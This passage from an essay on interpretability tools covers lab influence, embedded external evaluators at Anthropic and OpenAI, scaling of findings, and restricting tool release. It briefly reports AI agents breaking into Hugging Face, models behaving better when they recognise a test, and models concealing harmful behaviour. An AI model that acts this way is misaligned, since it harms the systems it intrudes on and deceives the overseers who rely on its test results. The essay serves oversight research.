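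A fault in an interpretability tool can be mistaken for a fact about the model. For example, Lindsey and colleagues describe how small models seem to look for a word that rhymes with "bent". Their graphs contain features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", as well as features for "-ent" itself. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder had split a single feature into pieces. More users would produce more graphs like these, but someone would still have to work out what they mean.

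### Whether laboratories set the agenda

A less favourable view is that free tools deepen outsiders' dependence. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI, and that companies gain influence by giving away software that others build on. They were writing about AI in general, but their argument extends easily to interpretability. Google chooses which models get SAEs, outsiders study those models, and Google can use what they find without paying for it.

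The choice of models supports this view. All five groups that tested SAEs on Gemma 2 were using a model that Google had chosen to release openly, and most used the suite that Google had trained for it. Laboratory staff also have a large say in what the field considers important. Nanda and Lindsey, for example, wrote the joint study's list of directions for future research.

Outsiders depended on laboratories' models long before anyone released interpretability suites such as Gemma Scope. Many of the early studies used OpenAI's GPT-2. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues found that by 2024, the models studied in papers had fallen further behind released models in size, and Gemma Scope came out too late that year to have caused much of the change. A better test would be to count how many papers used each model family before and after a suite appeared.

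Nanda and Lindsey's list is also broader than one would expect from people promoting their own tools. It includes automating simple linear probes, reading models' written reasoning on a large scale, and tracing answers to the training data. They even ask whether researchers need transcoders at all. A university group could work on several of these questions without any laboratory's artefacts.

Outsiders have influenced the laboratories in turn. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020, and Anthropic's researchers describe the Jacobian lens as a refinement of it. Outsiders also published unfavorable results about Google's SAEs, using weights Google had given them. Laboratories therefore seem to strongly influence which models outsiders study but have much less influence on what they conclude.

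### Access to the deployed model

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors of closed models need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers. With only that, auditors have to find failures largely by trial and error. If they also have the weights, they can search more systematically, study the activations, and retrain the model to reveal abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues say auditors also need information from outside the model, such as its training data and the developer's internal test results. On this view, free tools matter less than access, because even a perfect SAE for Google's open Gemma models would not give auditors access to its closed Gemini models.

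Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, made a similar case after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo argues that tests of a finished model couldn't have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company developing it before release, and the risk depends partly on how well that company monitors it. A model may also behave better than usual when it recognises a test.

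Until then, outside evaluators mostly worked with text. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through an API. METR also received the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published results.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". As of 5 October, both companies were still negotiating for strict control over publication, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic objected that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

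Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had started to give METR the promised access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the number of METR staff as six, with company hardware and office space. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators. Their terms vary a great deal:

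| Evaluator | What it can study | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not model architecture or customer data | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may challenge in public |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | A chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models, saved copies from training, training data, monitoring systems | Two reports, after redactions |
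| METR, at OpenAI | Saved copies, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, internal alignment tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Model internals during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

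OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks, starting in early December, and says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo's six staff have four months, under "scoped rules of access" (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

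In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's commitment. That seems fair, though the programme gives outsiders much more than METR had in June, and the evaluators can explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

Goodfire is the only one of these evaluators whose announced task is to read a model's internals. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the work as analysing models during training runs, for debugging and alignment. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and the relationship is unusually close for an independent assessment. OpenAI had earlier explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

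METR may not be able to do its own interpretability research with the access it has at Anthropic. Training a sparse autoencoder would reveal how many numbers each activation contains, which is part of the architecture that Anthropic keeps private. METR might still be able to use tools that Anthropic has already trained, but its checks of Anthropic's models would then depend on the company's own tools.

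These cases support Casper and colleagues on the main point. Outsiders gained access to closed models through agreements on the developers' terms, not through free tools. But access without good tools may achieve little. In Anthropic's auditing game, agents without an NLA hardly ever found the hidden motive, even though they had other interpretability tools. Goodfire's work at OpenAI also depends on methods that Goodfire developed on open models such as Llama and Kimi. Outsiders can learn to do this work on open models before a laboratory gives them access to its own.

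METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have twelve people in total, while anyone with an internet connection can use Neuronpedia. A service like NDIF could in principle let more people than those twelve study a closed model, because its users don't need to receive the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss similar technical safeguards for audits. A laboratory offering such a service would still have to limit what the returned activations revealed, and none seems to have offered one for a closed model so far.

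### Whether findings hold for larger models

For everyone without an agreement of this kind, the value of the tools depends on whether small open models resemble frontier ones. At least one important finding has carried over. Bricken and colleagues first extracted readable features from a single-layer model, and within a year Anthropic and OpenAI had done the same with Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. Researchers have also confirmed findings from larger models in smaller ones. In the Dallas example, Gemma 2 2B works out the state before naming its capital, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

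Researchers who study only small models could miss test awareness. Anthropic's researchers report that suppressing words such as "fake" and "fictional" in Claude's internal representations can bring out harmful behaviour that the model otherwise conceals. But the research cited in *vLLM-Lens* found test awareness only in a very large model. Someone who repeated the experiment on a 2-billion-parameter model might find nothing to suppress and wrongly conclude that frontier models don't have the problem. Planning may also be easy to miss in small models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* finds more of it in larger Qwen3 models, and Neuronpedia couldn't reproduce Anthropic's rhyme-planning result on a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

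These few cases suggest that findings about how models store information carry over to frontier models better than findings about behaviour that requires a capable model. Outsiders can get more evidence by studying several sizes of the same model, as Gemma Scope 2 allows. An effect that is equally strong at 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters is more likely to appear in a frontier model than an effect measured at only one size. An effect that grows with size deserves attention even if it is weak in every model tested. Neither pattern proves that a frontier model will show the effect, since frontier models also differ in their training, and only the laboratories can check.

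Researchers can repeat some closed-model experiments on open models. Anthropic trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and after the training the Jacobian lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" in its middle layers. An outside group could try the same training on Llama or Qwen and use the public lens to look for the same change. A success would show that the effect isn't peculiar to Claude, but a failure would be hard to interpret because the open model might be too weak.

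### The case for restricting release

Tools that help researchers understand a model's safeguards can also help someone weaken them. A developer that waits can still release later, but it cannot undo a mistaken release. Interpretability can make models more capable, as Alibaba hopes it will. These are reasonable grounds for caution, and they become stronger as open models improve.

The effect of restricting a tool depends on what it adds to existing methods. Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it without interpretability tools. AxBench found that simple averages of activations steer models better than Gemma Scope's SAEs do, so withholding the SAEs would have done little to hinder a malicious user. It would have greatly hindered researchers, because Delisle and Tan and others needed the released weights to find the faults they reported.

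Partial restrictions also have problems. Alibaba's licence forbids harmful uses, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone who already plans to break the law. The operator of a hosted service has more control because it can limit requests and refuse users, but outsiders can't examine the tool's weights. If laboratories alone decided what was too dangerous to share, they would also gain more influence over what outsiders study. Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors and because it is commercially sensitive. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason lay behind a decision to withhold a tool.

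The case for restricting the tools released so far looks weak. It would be stronger for a tool that weakened safeguards far more cheaply or completely than retraining does, especially if it worked on the most capable open models. A developer could check for this before release by giving one team the weights and the new tool, giving another team only the weights, and comparing how much each can weaken the safeguards on the same budget.
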